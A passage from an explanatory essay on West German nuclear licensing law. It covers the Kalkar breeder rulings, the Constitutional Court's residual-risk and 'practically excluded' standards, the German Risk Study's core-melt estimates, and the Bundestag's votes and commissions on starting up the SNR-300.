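For accidents, the applicant must instead assume that certain failures will happen, such as the break of a main cooling pipe, and show that the plant can control them. Engineers call these failures design-basis accidents. Choosing them matters more than almost any wording in the statute, because accidents on the list lead to extra steel, concrete and pumps, while authorities may treat others as part of the residual risk. The authorities made such a choice when they told the Kalkar builders to plan for a runaway chain reaction, and parliament had no vote on it.

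Two expert bodies do much of this work. One is the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the federal environment ministry on request or on its own initiative but cannot give orders. The licensing authorities of the Länder, the German states, examine what its advice means for a particular site and decide whether to act on it, according to the federal government and the Länder's *Recommendations and other regulations*.

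The Nuclear Safety Standards Commission writes the detailed technical standards, on subjects from building work and materials to instruments and the monitoring of radioactivity. An early overview, *Nuclear Safety Standards Commission of the Federal Republic of Germany*, reported 112 standards in the commission's programme, 45 of them final. The commission now has 35 members, seven each from the manufacturers, the operators, the nuclear authorities, the expert and advisory organisations, and other bodies in the field. A standard needs five-sixths of the votes, or 30 of 35, so any group can block one if all seven of its members vote against it.

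This voting rule fits badly with the Act. Parliament chose the strictest formula so that safety requirements would not have to wait for general agreement, yet the commission adopts a standard only when the industry, the experts and the authorities largely agree. Its standards will therefore probably resemble the generally recognised rules of technology, the slowest of the three formulas. This does no harm as long as the licensing authority checks whether a standard still matches current science and demands more if it does not.

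### Do the experts really decide?

Marburger reported a broader objection that open terms shift the decision about acceptable risk from parliament to authorities and courts, which can't cope with it and so fall back on technical rules that have no legal force. He took this seriously and recalled that the jurist Justus Wilhelm Hedemann had warned of a "flight into general clauses" in 1933. His own example of bad drafting was the Chemicals Act of 1980. One section refers to the state of scientific "findings", another to the state of scientific "finding", and a third to "secured" scientific findings, and he could not tell how the first two differed.

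The Nuclear Safety Standards Commission's democratic link is certainly thin. It shares the executive's indirect mandate from the voters because a minister appoints it, but manufacturers and operators hold 14 of its 35 seats, and none of its five groups consists of people who live near a plant. Marburger saw an advantage in technical committees weighing economic interests against safety, but he admitted that finding competent members and balancing the interests among them was often difficult in practice.

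Defenders of the system can answer that the committees do not make the final decision. Parliament may adopt a particular edition of a technical standard, because it then knows what it is adopting. But under the prevailing view in 1981, it may not bind citizens to whatever a private association writes in future, because that would give the association the power to make law. Marburger favoured a middle course, where the law presumes that a plant built to the technical rules meets the statutory standard, but a court can still find that it doesn't. A 1937 regulation already treated the rules of the German electrical engineers' association roughly this way. The official who relies on such a rule remains responsible for the licence, and a minister answers to parliament for the official.

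This reply addresses responsibility better than influence, since an official with no training in reactor physics will seldom overrule 30 specialists. Benda conceded that the committees' rules largely determine in practice what counts as the state of technology, and may even freeze it.

Lukes wanted the rules of special expert bodies to have the force of law. He even considered making these bodies subordinate specialist parliaments, which would have required amending the Basic Law. Benda wanted the members of expert committees to be chosen for their expertise, with room for minority opinions. He opposed filling the committees with representatives of social groups, as on the boards of public broadcasters, because he feared a second parliament alongside the real one.

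More importantly, Benda argued that the further rule-making moves away from the administration, the more parliament must set out in law about who sits on a committee and how it works. If parliament cannot write the technical requirements, it must at least settle the essential questions of institutions and procedure. This extends the essentiality doctrine to the committees, which the Kalkar judges had not done. Benda thought it would be constitutionally unsatisfactory for courts to treat the committees' rules as fully binding until parliament had settled those questions.

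## What is the residual risk, and why must every citizen bear it?

Residual risk is the possibility of harm that remains after the operator of a nuclear plant has taken every precaution the law requires. Section 7 doesn't specify how low the risk must be, so the Constitutional Court set a general standard. Officials may license a plant once harm is "practically excluded", and all citizens must bear the uncertainty that remains.

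### Residual damage and residual risk

The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished residual risk from residual damage. Residual damage is harm that a plant can be expected to cause. The Act does not allow even a minimal amount of it if it would violate the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law or any other fundamental right. Residual risk is the possibility of harm that nobody expects but nobody can completely rule out, and officials may license a plant despite it.

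The judges supported the ban on residual damage with a formal argument. Under Article 19(1), a statute that restricts a fundamental right must name that right. Section 12 of the Atomic Energy Act names the right to physical integrity, but section 7 names no right, so the judges concluded that parliament had not authorised officials to license harm. They reasoned similarly about the fear of a police state, holding that the Act can't be unconstitutional on that ground because it doesn't authorise totalitarian surveillance.

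Under this argument, if a plant is going to injure its neighbours, its licence is unlawful, but section 7 remains valid.

The distinction between residual damage and residual risk is much less clear for a population than for one person. If a plant's routine releases give each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, about ten of them will probably die. A lawyer could call this residual damage, because the deaths are expected, or residual risk, because nobody can say who will die. The farmer at Hönnepel had raised a similar problem when he told the Court that a large reprocessing plant would cause several hundred additional cancers for every year it ran. The judges made no finding on his figure and didn't explain how their distinction would apply to it. Two years later the Federal Administrative Court treated low doses of radiation as a matter of risk.

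### The duty to protect

Residual risk still needed a constitutional justification, because the Federal Constitutional Court held that a statute can be unconstitutional if carrying it out would seriously endanger fundamental rights. The government's side therefore could not rely on the argument that a future accident violates nobody's rights until it happens.

The judges relied on the state's duty to protect. Fundamental rights traditionally protect people from the state, but the Court also reads them as principles that bind the legislature, the administration and the courts in everything they do. Under Article 1(1), the state must also respect and protect human dignity. The law must therefore also limit dangers to fundamental rights, including those from a private company's reactor.

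In the lectures he and his colleagues gave, Ernst Benda traced the duty to two earlier rulings. In 1975 the Court had struck down a law permitting abortion in early pregnancy, ruling that the state must protect unborn life. In 1977 left-wing terrorists kidnapped the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer, and his family asked the Court to make the government release the prisoners the kidnappers wanted freed. The judges agreed that the state had to protect his life but refused to prescribe how. By the time of Kalkar, both the duty and the government's freedom to choose how to fulfil it were well established.

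According to the Court, whether the legislature must act, when, and with what kind of rule depends on the type of danger, how close and extensive it is, the type and rank of the interest at stake, and the rules that already exist. The possible consequences of nuclear energy are so grave that even a small probability of them requires the legislature to act.

This finding only partly favoured the farmer. The duty to protect requires the legislature to take suitable measures against a danger, and a strict licensing law may be suitable. Benda concluded that citizens have no fundamental right to a life without risk, but can demand that the state minimise it. To decide whether section 7 minimised risk, the judges had to say how much safety a law can reasonably require.

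### The argument from the limits of knowledge

The Federal Constitutional Court gave its answer in a few dense sentences in part B.II.4 of the ruling. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To estimate the harm a plant may cause, people mostly infer it from how often similar events happened in the past. If they lack enough experience, they must rely on simulations.
2. Knowledge gained in this way is only approximate, even when it takes the form of a law of nature. New experience can always correct it.
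3. A legislature that demanded rules excluding every danger with absolute certainty would therefore mistake the limits of human knowledge. It would also rule out almost any technology that needs the state's permission.
4. For the ordering of society, estimates based on practical reason must therefore suffice.
5. The Atomic Energy Act meets this standard for harm to life, health and property, because it permits a licence only if the state of science and technology makes such harm appear practically excluded.
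6. Any uncertainty beyond the threshold of practical reason comes from the limits of human knowledge. It is inescapable, and to that extent it is a "socially adequate" burden that all citizens must bear.

The claims about estimates and approximate knowledge concern the limits of knowledge and are hard to dispute. They resemble the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute a theory but never finally prove it. The judges even described experience as the latest state of possible error that nobody has yet refuted. No engineer can prove that a reactor vessel will never burst, because the next vessel may have a flaw that nobody has thought of.

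The warning that absolute safety would rule out almost every technology combines a fact with a value judgement. Dams, aircraft and chemical works would all fail such a test, but that is an argument against the test only for someone who thinks losing them would be unacceptable. Most critics of nuclear power were also making a narrower demand. They could require absolute safety only from technologies that may devastate a country, and keep the dams and aircraft. An administrative court in Freiburg had taken roughly this view in 1977, when it required builders to rule out absolutely that a reactor vessel could burst.

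The limits of knowledge weaken this narrower demand too, but they don't show that the state must allow nuclear power. If nobody can prove that a reactor is absolutely safe, requiring such proof amounts to banning reactors. A country then has to choose between tolerating some risk and doing without the technology. Parliament had made that fundamental decision in 1959.

The claim that practical reason must suffice is a value judgement. "Practical reason" is Immanuel Kant's term for the faculty that tells people what they ought to do, but the judges seem to have meant something closer to the sound judgement a sensible person uses when neither proof nor complete safety is available. They did not derive the standard from an article of the Basic Law. Benda thought the standard almost self-evident for technical safety law, but admitted that it can't set a sure boundary, because applying it involves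 an evaluation.

The last step is the most doubtful. No one can avoid all uncertainty, but the state can avoid the uncertainty about a particular reactor by refusing to license it, and a country can avoid the residual risk of nuclear power by choosing not to use it.

The judges also attributed residual risk entirely to the limits of human knowledge, which explain only some of it. They explain the risk from a fault that nobody has imagined. But engineers may know quite well that a certain pair of pumps will fail together about once in a million years. If officials then decide that a third pump isn't worth having, they are accepting a risk they understand, perhaps for good reasons.

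The term "socially adequate" comes from criminal law, where it describes conduct, such as running a railway with ordinary care, that is so normal in a society that it isn't a wrong even if it sometimes leads to harm. Applied to reactors, it means that a neighbour can insist on every required precaution but can't stop the plant because of the risk that remains. The ruling hardly discusses the separate question of whether it is fair to impose this risk on people who never agreed to it.

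### The graver the harm, the smaller the tolerable chance

Under the Court's rule, the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it must be. The rule comes from the law on police powers, and German lawyers call it the *Je-desto-Formel* ("the more, the more").

The police may step in when there is a danger, meaning a situation that is likely enough to lead to harm if nobody intervenes. How likely it must be depends on what is at stake. Marburger (1981) noted that even a remote possibility of harm can exceptionally count as a danger. In the volume by Benda and colleagues, Fritz Ossenbühl, who had written the operating company's legal opinion in the Kalkar case, gave the common examples of an anonymous bomb threat and a vague suspicion of an epidemic. Most bomb threats are empty, but the police may still clear the building. Ossenbühl observed that such cases are exceptions in ordinary police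 law but the norm in nuclear law, where the probability of harm is close to zero and the harm may be catastrophic.

Some illustrative numbers make the rule clearer, though neither the Court nor the Act contains anything like them. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a country accepts an accident that kills 10 people if its probability is no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected harm at that limit is 10 × 1/1,000, or 0.01 deaths a year. To stay within it, an accident that kills 10,000 people must have a probability of no more than 0.01/10,000, or 1 in 1,000,000 a year, which is a thousand times smaller because the harm is a thousand times greater.

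The ruling does not require the probability to fall in exact proportion to the harm. A country might fear one disaster with 10,000 deaths much more than a thousand accidents with 10 deaths each, because a disaster can destroy a whole region and the institutions that would help the survivors. It could then require the probability to fall with the square of the harm. Starting from the same small accident, the limit for 10,000 deaths would be 1 in a billion a year instead of 1 in a million. Both rules satisfy the words "the graver, the smaller", but they would lead to very different reactors.

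Taken alone, the rule would push the tolerable probability towards zero as the possible harm grows, and at zero it would require the absolute safety that the judges had rejected. Practical reason limits the rule, so officials don't have to guard against a danger they can sensibly treat as excluded.

Very small probabilities are also hard to verify. Insurers can predict road deaths well because they have records of many accidents. Ossenbühl pointed out that predictions about reactors come almost entirely from calculation, and that technical experience can confirm only small parts of it. To observe a failure expected once in a million years, engineers would need to run about a thousand reactors for a thousand years. The rule therefore requires the smallest probabilities in cases where nobody can check them against experience.

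### Breuer's three zones

The threshold of practical reason came from a 1978 article by the law professor Rüdiger Breuer on averting danger and taking precautions against risk in nuclear law. The Federal Constitutional Court cited the article for the statement that harm must appear practically excluded.

Breuer divided possible harms into three zones. A danger is a possible harm likely enough, given its gravity, that the state must avert it. Below that is the zone of precaution, where harm is uncertain and rather unlikely but still calls for measures against it. The lowest zone is residual risk, where nobody has to do anything further.

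The difference between danger and precaution matters mainly because it affects how much operators must spend. Benda writes that Breuer and Marburger thought operators must avert a danger whatever the cost, but must take precautions against smaller risks only if the precautions are technically feasible and economically reasonable. On this view, operators wouldn't have to build a steel shell that costs hundreds of millions and hardly improves safety, unless it's needed to avert a danger.

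In the Kalkar ruling, the court didn't say whether officials may consider cost. But its rule against licensing a plant when engineers can't yet provide a necessary precaution is hard to reconcile with a zone of risk where feasibility limits what the operator must do. As a compromise, Benda suggested that the constitution allowed officials to consider cost when deciding where residual risk begins, but not when deciding whether science calls for a precaution. In practice these questions are hard to separate, because an official who considers a precaution too expensive can usually describe the risk it would reduce as residual.

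Other lawyers doubted that the three zones were useful. The Act refers only to precaution against damage, and section 7 doesn't mention risk. Ossenbühl preferred a single concept of danger covering every combination of probability and harm, because otherwise nobody could say where danger ends and risk begins. He listed more than a dozen competing terms that lawyers had invented, including "residual risk" and "risk residue", and considered them a sign of helplessness. Benda likewise thought the line between danger and precaution had little constitutional importance. He cared about the line between precaution and residual risk, and called its position extremely controversial.

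Ossenbühl also reviewed the ways courts and scholars had tried to find that line, and found none sufficient by itself. Defining residual risk as whatever needs no further precaution is circular. Demanding the best possible protection sets no limit either, since builders could even put the reactor underground. Comparison with other hazards can put nuclear risk in perspective, but roughly 15,000 road deaths a year in West Germany can't justify a single additional death from a reactor. He was more willing to compare a plant's radiation with natural radiation, which everyone receives from birth. In his view, all the legitimate considerations together determine what practical reason requires. This is probably the best description of how lawyers use the standard, but it gives officials no rule for weighing the considerations.

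Engineers had meanwhile set their own limit on which accidents a plant had to withstand. Dieter Smidt, who headed the institute for reactor development at Karlsruhe, described in the same volume how early designers protected a plant against the "maximum credible accident". They assumed that safety systems able to cope with that could cope with everything else worth considering. The German term, abbreviated GAU, means the greatest accident that one has to assume. Many people thought it meant the greatest accident possible, but larger accidents were always possible. Smidt admitted that the limit was ultimately arbitrary, however conscientiously the designers had set it, and that deciding what was "credible" required a judgement that went beyond engineering. The later list of design-basis accidents depends on the same judgement.

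### The German Risk Study

Breuer's article and the Kalkar ruling appeared while engineers were trying to replace such judgements with calculated probabilities. The research ministry commissioned the German Risk Study in spring 1976. It was the first comprehensive risk analysis of a nuclear power station in West Germany and largely followed the methods of a 1975 American study, according to *German Risk Study Nuclear Power Plants Phase B* (1990) by GRS (Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit), a company that assesses reactor safety. The study examined Biblis B, a pressurised water reactor that had started up in 1976, and did not cover breeder reactors such as the one at Kalkar.

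The engineers started from events that can set off an accident, such as a leak in a cooling pipe, and estimated how often each would happen. They then followed the accident step by step, asking at each step whether a safety system would work. To estimate how often a system would fail, they combined the failure rates of its pumps, valves and controls, which they knew from experience. In a simplified example, if a leak occurs once in 100 years and the emergency cooling fails in 1 of 1,000 attempts, an uncooled leak will occur about once in 100,000 years. The result leaves out any accident that begins with an event missing from the list, and it is far too low if a single cause, such as a fire, can disable several systems that the engineers treated as independent.

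Phase A of the study appeared in 1979 and Phase B in 1989. The main figures are in *Deutsche Risikostudie Kernkraftwerke, Phase B* (1989), the federal government's answer to questions from the Greens in the Bundestag.

| Expected frequency at Biblis B | Phase A (1979) | Phase B (1989) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that the safety systems do not control as designed | 9 in 100,000 years | about 3 in 100,000 years |
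| Core melt | 9 in 100,000 years | about 4 in 1,000,000 years |

In a core melt, the nuclear fuel overheats and melts, and large amounts of radioactive material may escape if the containment also fails. Phase A assumed that every accident beyond the control of the safety systems would end in a core melt, so its two figures are the same. In Phase B, the engineers found that such accidents develop slowly and that operators could often restore cooling or lower the pressure. They estimated that these emergency measures would prevent a core melt in about nine out of ten cases.

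The estimated frequency of a core melt therefore fell by a factor of more than 20, but only a factor of three came from better control by the safety systems. Most of the rest came from counting emergency measures that Phase A had ignored. The federal government conceded that the engineers had not finished evaluating these measures and so had not worked out how uncertain this part of the estimate was. The study's most reassuring result, the figure of 4 in a million, is therefore one of its least secure.

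The safety systems had improved. The frequency of the accidents that both phases examined fell by a factor of more than five, mostly because the operator had modified the plant after Phase A. But Phase B also included accidents that Phase A had left out, and these made up over 40 per cent of the new total. The engineers of 1979 had evidently missed a good deal, which supports the Court's point that such knowledge is always provisional.

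Phase B didn't recalculate the harm outside the plant. The government argued that extra safety systems make a disaster less likely but hardly affect how bad the worst one could be. But it acknowledged that newer models would generally predict more deaths and illness from the same release of radioactivity. The Court's rule requires a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, so officials need current estimates of both, and Phase B updated only the probabilities. It also excluded sabotage, as GRS stated in its scope, although protection against sabotage is one of the six conditions for a licence.

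The yearly risk of a core melt at one reactor can understate the risk to a country with many reactors. For illustration, 20 reactors like Biblis B, each running for 30 years, would accumulate 600 reactor-years. At the frequency from Phase A, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would be about 5 per cent. It would be just under 2 per cent using Phase B's other estimates but assuming that emergency measures never worked, and about a quarter of 1 per cent using Phase B's own figure for core melt. Few people would describe a 5 per cent chance as practically excluded. The German reactors differed too much for this to be a forecast, but officials who judge each plant separately can miss a total risk that parliament might care about.

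In 1989 the government did use the Court's phrase, telling the Greens that the layered safety systems of German reactors made a core melt "practically excluded". It did not say how infrequent a core melt had to be to count as practically excluded. It also described plans for disaster relief after a core melt and research on preventing hydrogen explosions during one. Under Breuer's scheme nobody has to prepare for residual risk, but preparing is sensible because a judgement that something is practically excluded can be wrong.

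### Why lawyers resisted a number

Smidt expected the risk studies to embarrass the legislature, because once engineers could calculate a risk, even imprecisely, it seemed natural to ask parliament what level it would accept. He quoted an experienced Bavarian lawyer who objected that parliament would then be sentencing a certain number of people to death with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Smidt understood the difficulty but thought avoiding the question was a little like an ostrich hiding its head.

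The lawyer's objection would apply equally to a parliament that permits reactors without stating a number, because such a parliament exposes people to the same risk. Stating a number makes the acceptance of risk visible, which is uncomfortable for politicians but is what one would expect from a democratic decision.

Experts put the chance that a reactor's pressure vessel would burst at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per year of operation. Ossenbühl asked by what criterion a lawyer could decide that one such probability requires a precaution and a slightly different one doesn't. That criterion can't be derived from the calculation itself. Administrative courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether this danger required builders to add a protective shell.

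Some writers thought the legislature should set the figure. Ossenbühl recognized that the essentiality doctrine supported this view, but he objected that residual risk depends on the individual plant, and judging individual plants is not normally a task for legislation. He also objected that a fixed figure might sacrifice the dynamic protection the Court had praised. He thought the government could at most issue ordinances on dangers common to many plants, and he doubted that the time had come even for that.

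A legal maximum would preserve dynamic protection if officials could tighten it. The uncertainty of the estimates is a more serious problem. If the result can change severalfold when engineers add accidents to their list or count emergency measures, an operator may meet a legal limit by improving the calculation instead of the plant. In 1989, the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, said that Biblis B was three times safer than before. The federal government had to explain that he was referring only to how often the safety systems would fail to control an accident.

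Smidt valued the studies mainly for finding weak points. Phase A had found that a relief valve might stick open and had called for an additional automatic valve. According to Smidt, the German engineers made this recommendation before March 1979, when such a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators noticed too late, and part of the core melted.

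Estimating probabilities can also reveal precautions that do more harm than good. Under the older method, designers assumed that the largest cooling pipe would suddenly break, however unlikely that was, and had to prevent the broken end from whipping about and hitting other equipment. Smidt warned that they could surround the pipes with so many heavy supports that inspectors could not examine the pipes properly, or would receive unnecessary radiation while trying.

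## What must parliament do when knowledge or judgement changes?

In 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld a decision that parliament had made in 1959, before any nuclear power station was running in West Germany. The judges knew that the knowledge behind that decision would become outdated, so they held that the legislature may have to re-examine a decision when later developments undermine its basis. German politicians have reconsidered nuclear power many times since then, but it's much less clear that they did so because of this duty.

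### The duty and who decides when it applies

The Federal Constitutional Court worded the duty cautiously. If new developments that parliament could not foresee call the basis of its decision into question, the constitution "may" oblige it to examine whether the decision should still stand. After that review, parliament can leave the law as it is.

The Münster judges had worried about dangers such as a plutonium economy that erodes civil liberties. The Court held that as long as reasonable people can doubt whether such dangers will arise, every state body must do its best to recognise them in time and counter them by constitutional means. If the dangers later become at all probable, the legislature must act again. But the Court left that judgement to the "responsible political organs", so parliament and the government decide for themselves whether parliament has a duty to act.

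The judges exercised this restraint because only the future would show whether the breeder was useful or harmful, and the law contains no criteria for choosing between forecasts. In such uncertainty, they reasoned, the legislature and the government bear the political responsibility, and a court should not replace their assessment with its own. The Court also declined to hear evidence on the Münster judges' fears, because these depended mainly on very general political developments.

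This reasoning is convincing for questions that no expert witness could have answered, such as whether guards and security checks would change German society by 2020. It is weaker for technical questions on which the parties had given the Court figures, such as how much plutonium a fleet of breeders would need. Judges can also check whether parliament has examined a matter without deciding whether it reached the right answer. In 1978 the Court set no such test and no deadline for reviewing the matter again.

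### Why it mattered that Kalkar was a prototype

The Münster judges wanted parliament to settle the consequences of breeders before officials licensed the first one. The Federal Constitutional Court saw no need for this, because the government had always described the SNR-300 as only a prototype. Building and running it would help to prepare a decision on using breeders on an industrial scale, but did not amount to one. Parliament would make that decision in the 1990s at the earliest. The constitution therefore allowed parliament to wait before examining the technology's wider consequences, including its waste.

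Much of the ruling depends on this argument. Section 7 has no special rule for prototypes, so officials could have licensed any number of breeders under the same six conditions. If the SNR-300 had been the first of a series, the Court would have had to decide whether parliament could let a plutonium economy grow licence by licence. Because the judges treated the plant as an experiment, they could leave that question to a later parliament and its duty to revisit the decision.

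An experiment costing billions creates its own reasons to continue. Otto Keck studied the project's files and interviewed participants for a doctoral thesis at the University of Sussex, which Marth respected despite disagreeing with much of it. Keck criticised the weak scrutiny of the project in its early years, above all the lack of parliamentary control. The companies had little reason to question the Karlsruhe centre's optimistic economics, since their subsidies depended on the project. Keck also thought that the planners had greatly underestimated the world's uranium supply and that breeders would hardly make sense before the mid-twenty-first century. If he was right, the original case for breeders was already failing for economic reasons, even without an accident.

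The politicians disagreed about what the experiment was for. In September 1978 Horst-Ludwig Riemer, the North Rhine-Westphalian minister responsible for the licence, proposed replacing the uranium around the core with thorium, so that the reactor would destroy plutonium instead of breeding it. By Marth's figures, the reactor could have consumed at most 5 per cent of the plutonium from West Germany's light-water reactors.

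### The vote of December 1978

The Court decided the case in August 1978 but did not announce its reasons until 8 December. The Bundestag debated the reactor six days later. The Social Democrats (SPD) governed in coalition with the smaller, liberal Free Democrats (FDP), and six FDP members intended to vote against further construction at Kalkar. According to Marth, they agreed to abstain only after three FDP ministers threatened to resign.

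The coalition's compromise resolution, quoted in a Bundestag commission report, called for construction and research to continue so that parliament could eventually decide for or against this type of reactor with better knowledge and precise criteria. Because doubts remained, the Bundestag "expected" to decide again before the SNR-300 could start up. This condition became known as parliament's reservation.

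The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 8/125* (1978) records close roll-call votes on Kalkar. A motion by the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) lost by 225 votes to 237. The resolution then passed by 230 to 225, with six FDP members abstaining. If those six had voted against it, it would have failed by one vote. Nearly all the votes against the resolution came from the CDU/CSU, who supported the breeder reactor, so the result doesn't measure opposition to the reactor.

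One of their speakers, Paul Laufs, said in terms close to the Court's that his party knew of no new findings that required revising the fundamental decision for nuclear energy, including the advanced reactors. He said that about a thousand West Germans had died in gas explosions since the country's first nuclear power stations opened, and about twice as many from gas poisoning. He asked whether those deaths were easier to accept than deaths from radiation.

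Torsten Wolfgramm of the FDP answered that doubts had grown because the safety measures were becoming more and more complicated. At a conference in Mainz, his party had wanted to make the next construction licence depend on the findings of a parliamentary commission. Wolfgramm now defended the weaker compromise, arguing that research had not yet produced enough results for a decision and that the Bundestag would stay in control step by step. He added that cost must play no part in deciding whether to continue.

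The duty to revisit probably did not cause this resolution. The committee recommendation that members voted on, the Bundestag's *Erste Beschlußempfehlung und Erster Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft* (1978), is dated 8 December, the day the Court announced its reasons. The FDP's demands and the coalition's tiny majority explain the resolution much better. Wolfgramm said that parliament kept its political responsibility regardless of what the Court had ruled about the executive's powers.

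### The commission and the rival risk studies

Both sides of the Bundestag wanted a commission of inquiry, in which members of parliament sit with outside experts. The first met from 1979 and, according to Marth, had seven members of parliament and eight experts. The Bundestag asked it to advise on starting up the SNR-300 and to examine how nuclear energy might affect society and what giving it up would involve. The Münster judges had wanted parliament to consider these questions.

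The commission accepted the breeder as a research project and found that Kalkar alone would not create the problems of a plutonium economy. It also discussed a known weakness of reactors this size, which is that the chain reaction speeds up if sodium boils away from the core. The members decided against proposing a legal limit on this effect because a fixed value for one property could make the whole design worse. A majority in the Bundestag commission recommended developing both energy saving and nuclear technology during the 1980s, so that the country could decide in about 1990 whether to use nuclear power in the long term.

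The commission required the Kalkar reactor to be at least as safe as a modern pressurised water reactor. Members of the Bundestag asked the government whether it made sense to compare a prototype with existing reactors, since the prototype's purpose was to provide the experience needed for such a comparison. The commission nevertheless called for two studies and wanted scientists with opposing views of the breeder to take part.

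The first study dealt with a runaway chain reaction in the core, a possible accident that had already delayed the builders by years. Engineers call it a Bethe-Tait accident, after the physicists Hans Bethe and J. H. Tait, who first estimated its force in 1956. If the fuel in a fast reactor melts and slumps together, the reaction can accelerate within a fraction of a second. The fuel then vaporises and expands violently against the reactor vessel. The designers had made the SNR-300 to withstand 370 megajoules of mechanical energy, about the energy in 90 kilograms of TNT.

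The Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre reviewed all the studies it could find of such accidents. It concluded that even a pessimistic calculation for the SNR-300 gave less than 100 megajoules, and that a release above 370 megajoules was "practically excluded", the phrase the Court had used in 1978. The American critic Richard Webb had calculated much higher figures, which the Karlsruhe team attributed to calculation errors and unrealistic conditions. Bethe wrote to the commission that his early paper had been "far too conservative" and that he had great confidence in the Karlsruhe group. His support matters a lot because the centre had started the breeder project and was hardly neutral about it.

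The second study compared Kalkar's overall risk with that of Biblis B. GRS, the company behind the German Risk Study, led the work with help from Karlsruhe and an American firm. The Munich physicist Jochen Benecke received a subcontract for a parallel investigation and formed the Research Group on Fast Breeders with freelance colleagues from Bremen and Heidelberg.

The GRS team calculated that even the worst accident at Kalkar would cause no early deaths from radiation sickness, because nobody would receive a high enough dose. The 1979 risk study had put the maximum for a pressurised water reactor at 14,500 such deaths. The team estimated that later harm, mainly cancers, would be nearly ten times lower than for a pressurised water reactor. Benecke's group also expected fewer early deaths than from a water reactor, but more later illness and a much larger area of contaminated land.

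The two teams differed mainly in their assumptions. Benecke's group assumed that the containment would fail at once, for example because a heavy cover flew into it, and that half of the less volatile radioactive substances, which include plutonium, would escape. It rated the biological effect of alpha radiation five times as high as the international standard and the body's uptake of plutonium ten times as high. Together, these two ratings make the calculated harm from a given amount of plutonium about fifty times as great. According to Marth, the group's results differed only slightly from those of GRS once its assumptions were corrected.

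Marth was a project insider and is hostile to the critics, so his account should be read with some caution. But his objection that Benecke's group estimated no probabilities is hard to answer, because a list of consequences without probabilities can't show whether one reactor is riskier than another. The GRS team did estimate probabilities, but not from experience. It asked 15 well-known experts and institutions in Germany and abroad to estimate how likely a release above 370 megajoules was. This is a reasonable method when nobody has data, but the result is a summary of opinion.

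The timetable also favoured GRS. The Bundestag had asked the second commission, which took over after the 1980 election, for a recommendation by 31 July 1982. GRS delivered its report on 30 April, but the critics' final report arrived only in September, and the two teams never wrote the joint conclusion that might have narrowed their differences. On 23 September the commission voted 11 to 5 to recommend starting up the reactor. It found the risk to be in the same range as that of light-water reactors and called the reactor politically acceptable. One member considered the experiment with a parallel investigation a failure.

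The Bundestag lifted its reservation on 3 December 1982. By then the FDP had switched coalition partners and the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl had become chancellor. Most Social Democrats voted against the reactor that their own government had spent years building, while some of its supporters in the party stayed away. Their former research minister, Andreas von Bülow, had defended its funding in July but wanted to mothball it a few months later.

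Parliament got the second vote it had asked for in 1978, based on two years of expert work, but the vote came late. The cost estimate had risen from 3.2 billion marks in 1979 to about 6.5 billion, and Riesenhuber, the new research minister, concluded that construction was so far advanced that the only options were to finish the plant or abandon it. By 1982 it was harder to follow the rule Wolfgramm had stated in 1978, that cost should play no part in the decision.

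### A finished reactor without an operating licence

The builders completed the reactor in May 1985, when they filled its primary circuits with sodium. That month the Social Democrats won another absolute majority in North Rhine-Westphalia, whose ministers still had to license the fuel loading and the start-up. Friedhelm Farthmann, who had signed about a dozen of the earlier licences as a minister, now led the party's group in the state parliament. He urged people not to light "this hellfire" and said the state would, if necessary, keep litigating until the breeder died a gentle death.

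The state issued its last licence for Kalkar in October 1985. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Every further licence for Kalkar required a provisional favourable assessment of the whole plant, and that summer Reimut Jochimsen, the minister now in charge, announced that he could no longer give one, though his ministry had done so nine months earlier. He cited similarities with the Chernobyl reactor, doubts about the earlier calculations of a Bethe-Tait accident, and technical faults during testing, including a sodium fire on the roof. In spring 1987 he said he intended to refuse the licence to load the fuel.

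Chernobyl was a new development, so it was right to ask whether it changed the assessment of Kalkar. The Reactor Safety Commission examined this and found the two designs fundamentally different. The Soviet reactor could become unstable and had nothing to contain a runaway reaction, and its burning graphite had made the accident worse. In autumn 1987 the commission also heard experts from France, Britain, Japan and the United States, who agreed that their countries treated Bethe-Tait accidents in breeders like the SNR-300 as part of the residual risk. On the technical evidence, the state's comparison with Chernobyl was weak. Its doubts about the accident calculations were better supported, since two critical scientists had obtained much higher releases with an American computer program in 1984. However, Karlsruhe specialists traced those results to numerical errors.

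In the Bundestag, the Greens and the Social Democrats tried to change the fundamental decision itself. The Greens introduced a bill in 1984 to close all reactors immediately, which parliament rejected in December 1986. The Social Democrats then introduced a bill to prevent any new reactor from starting up, including the finished one at Kalkar. According to the Bundestag records, it would also have changed the purpose of the Atomic Energy Act from promoting nuclear energy to ending it. The governing majority rejected this bill too, according to a 2012 history of German nuclear law by the Bremen lawyer Gerd Winter. If parliament had a duty to revisit its decision, considering and voting on these bills was enough to meet it.

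### Kalkar II

The state governments administer the Atomic Energy Act on behalf of the federal government, which can give them instructions under Article 85 of the Basic Law. On 27 April 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, used this power to tell North Rhine-Westphalia to accept his view of the provisional overall assessment and the Reactor Safety Commission's findings on Chernobyl, and to order no further expert reports on the comparison. The state went to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the instruction violated its rights as a state, was disproportionate and too vague, and wrongly imposed one body's scientific opinion.

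The Court rejected every part of the complaint on 22 May 1990, in the decision known as Kalkar II. It held that dealing with the applicant and the public is always the state's task, but that the federal government may take over deciding the substance of a case whenever it chooses. The state must then obey federal instructions, even those it thinks unlawful, unless they demand something utterly irresponsible. The federal government alone is responsible for the content of its instructions.

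The first Kalkar ruling left the assessment of individual risks to the executive. The second made clear that the federal minister's judgement prevails when federal and state ministers disagree about new evidence. This keeps the law uniform across the country, but a state ministry may have to sign a licence it considers dangerous. The exception for utterly irresponsible instructions offers only very narrow protection against this.

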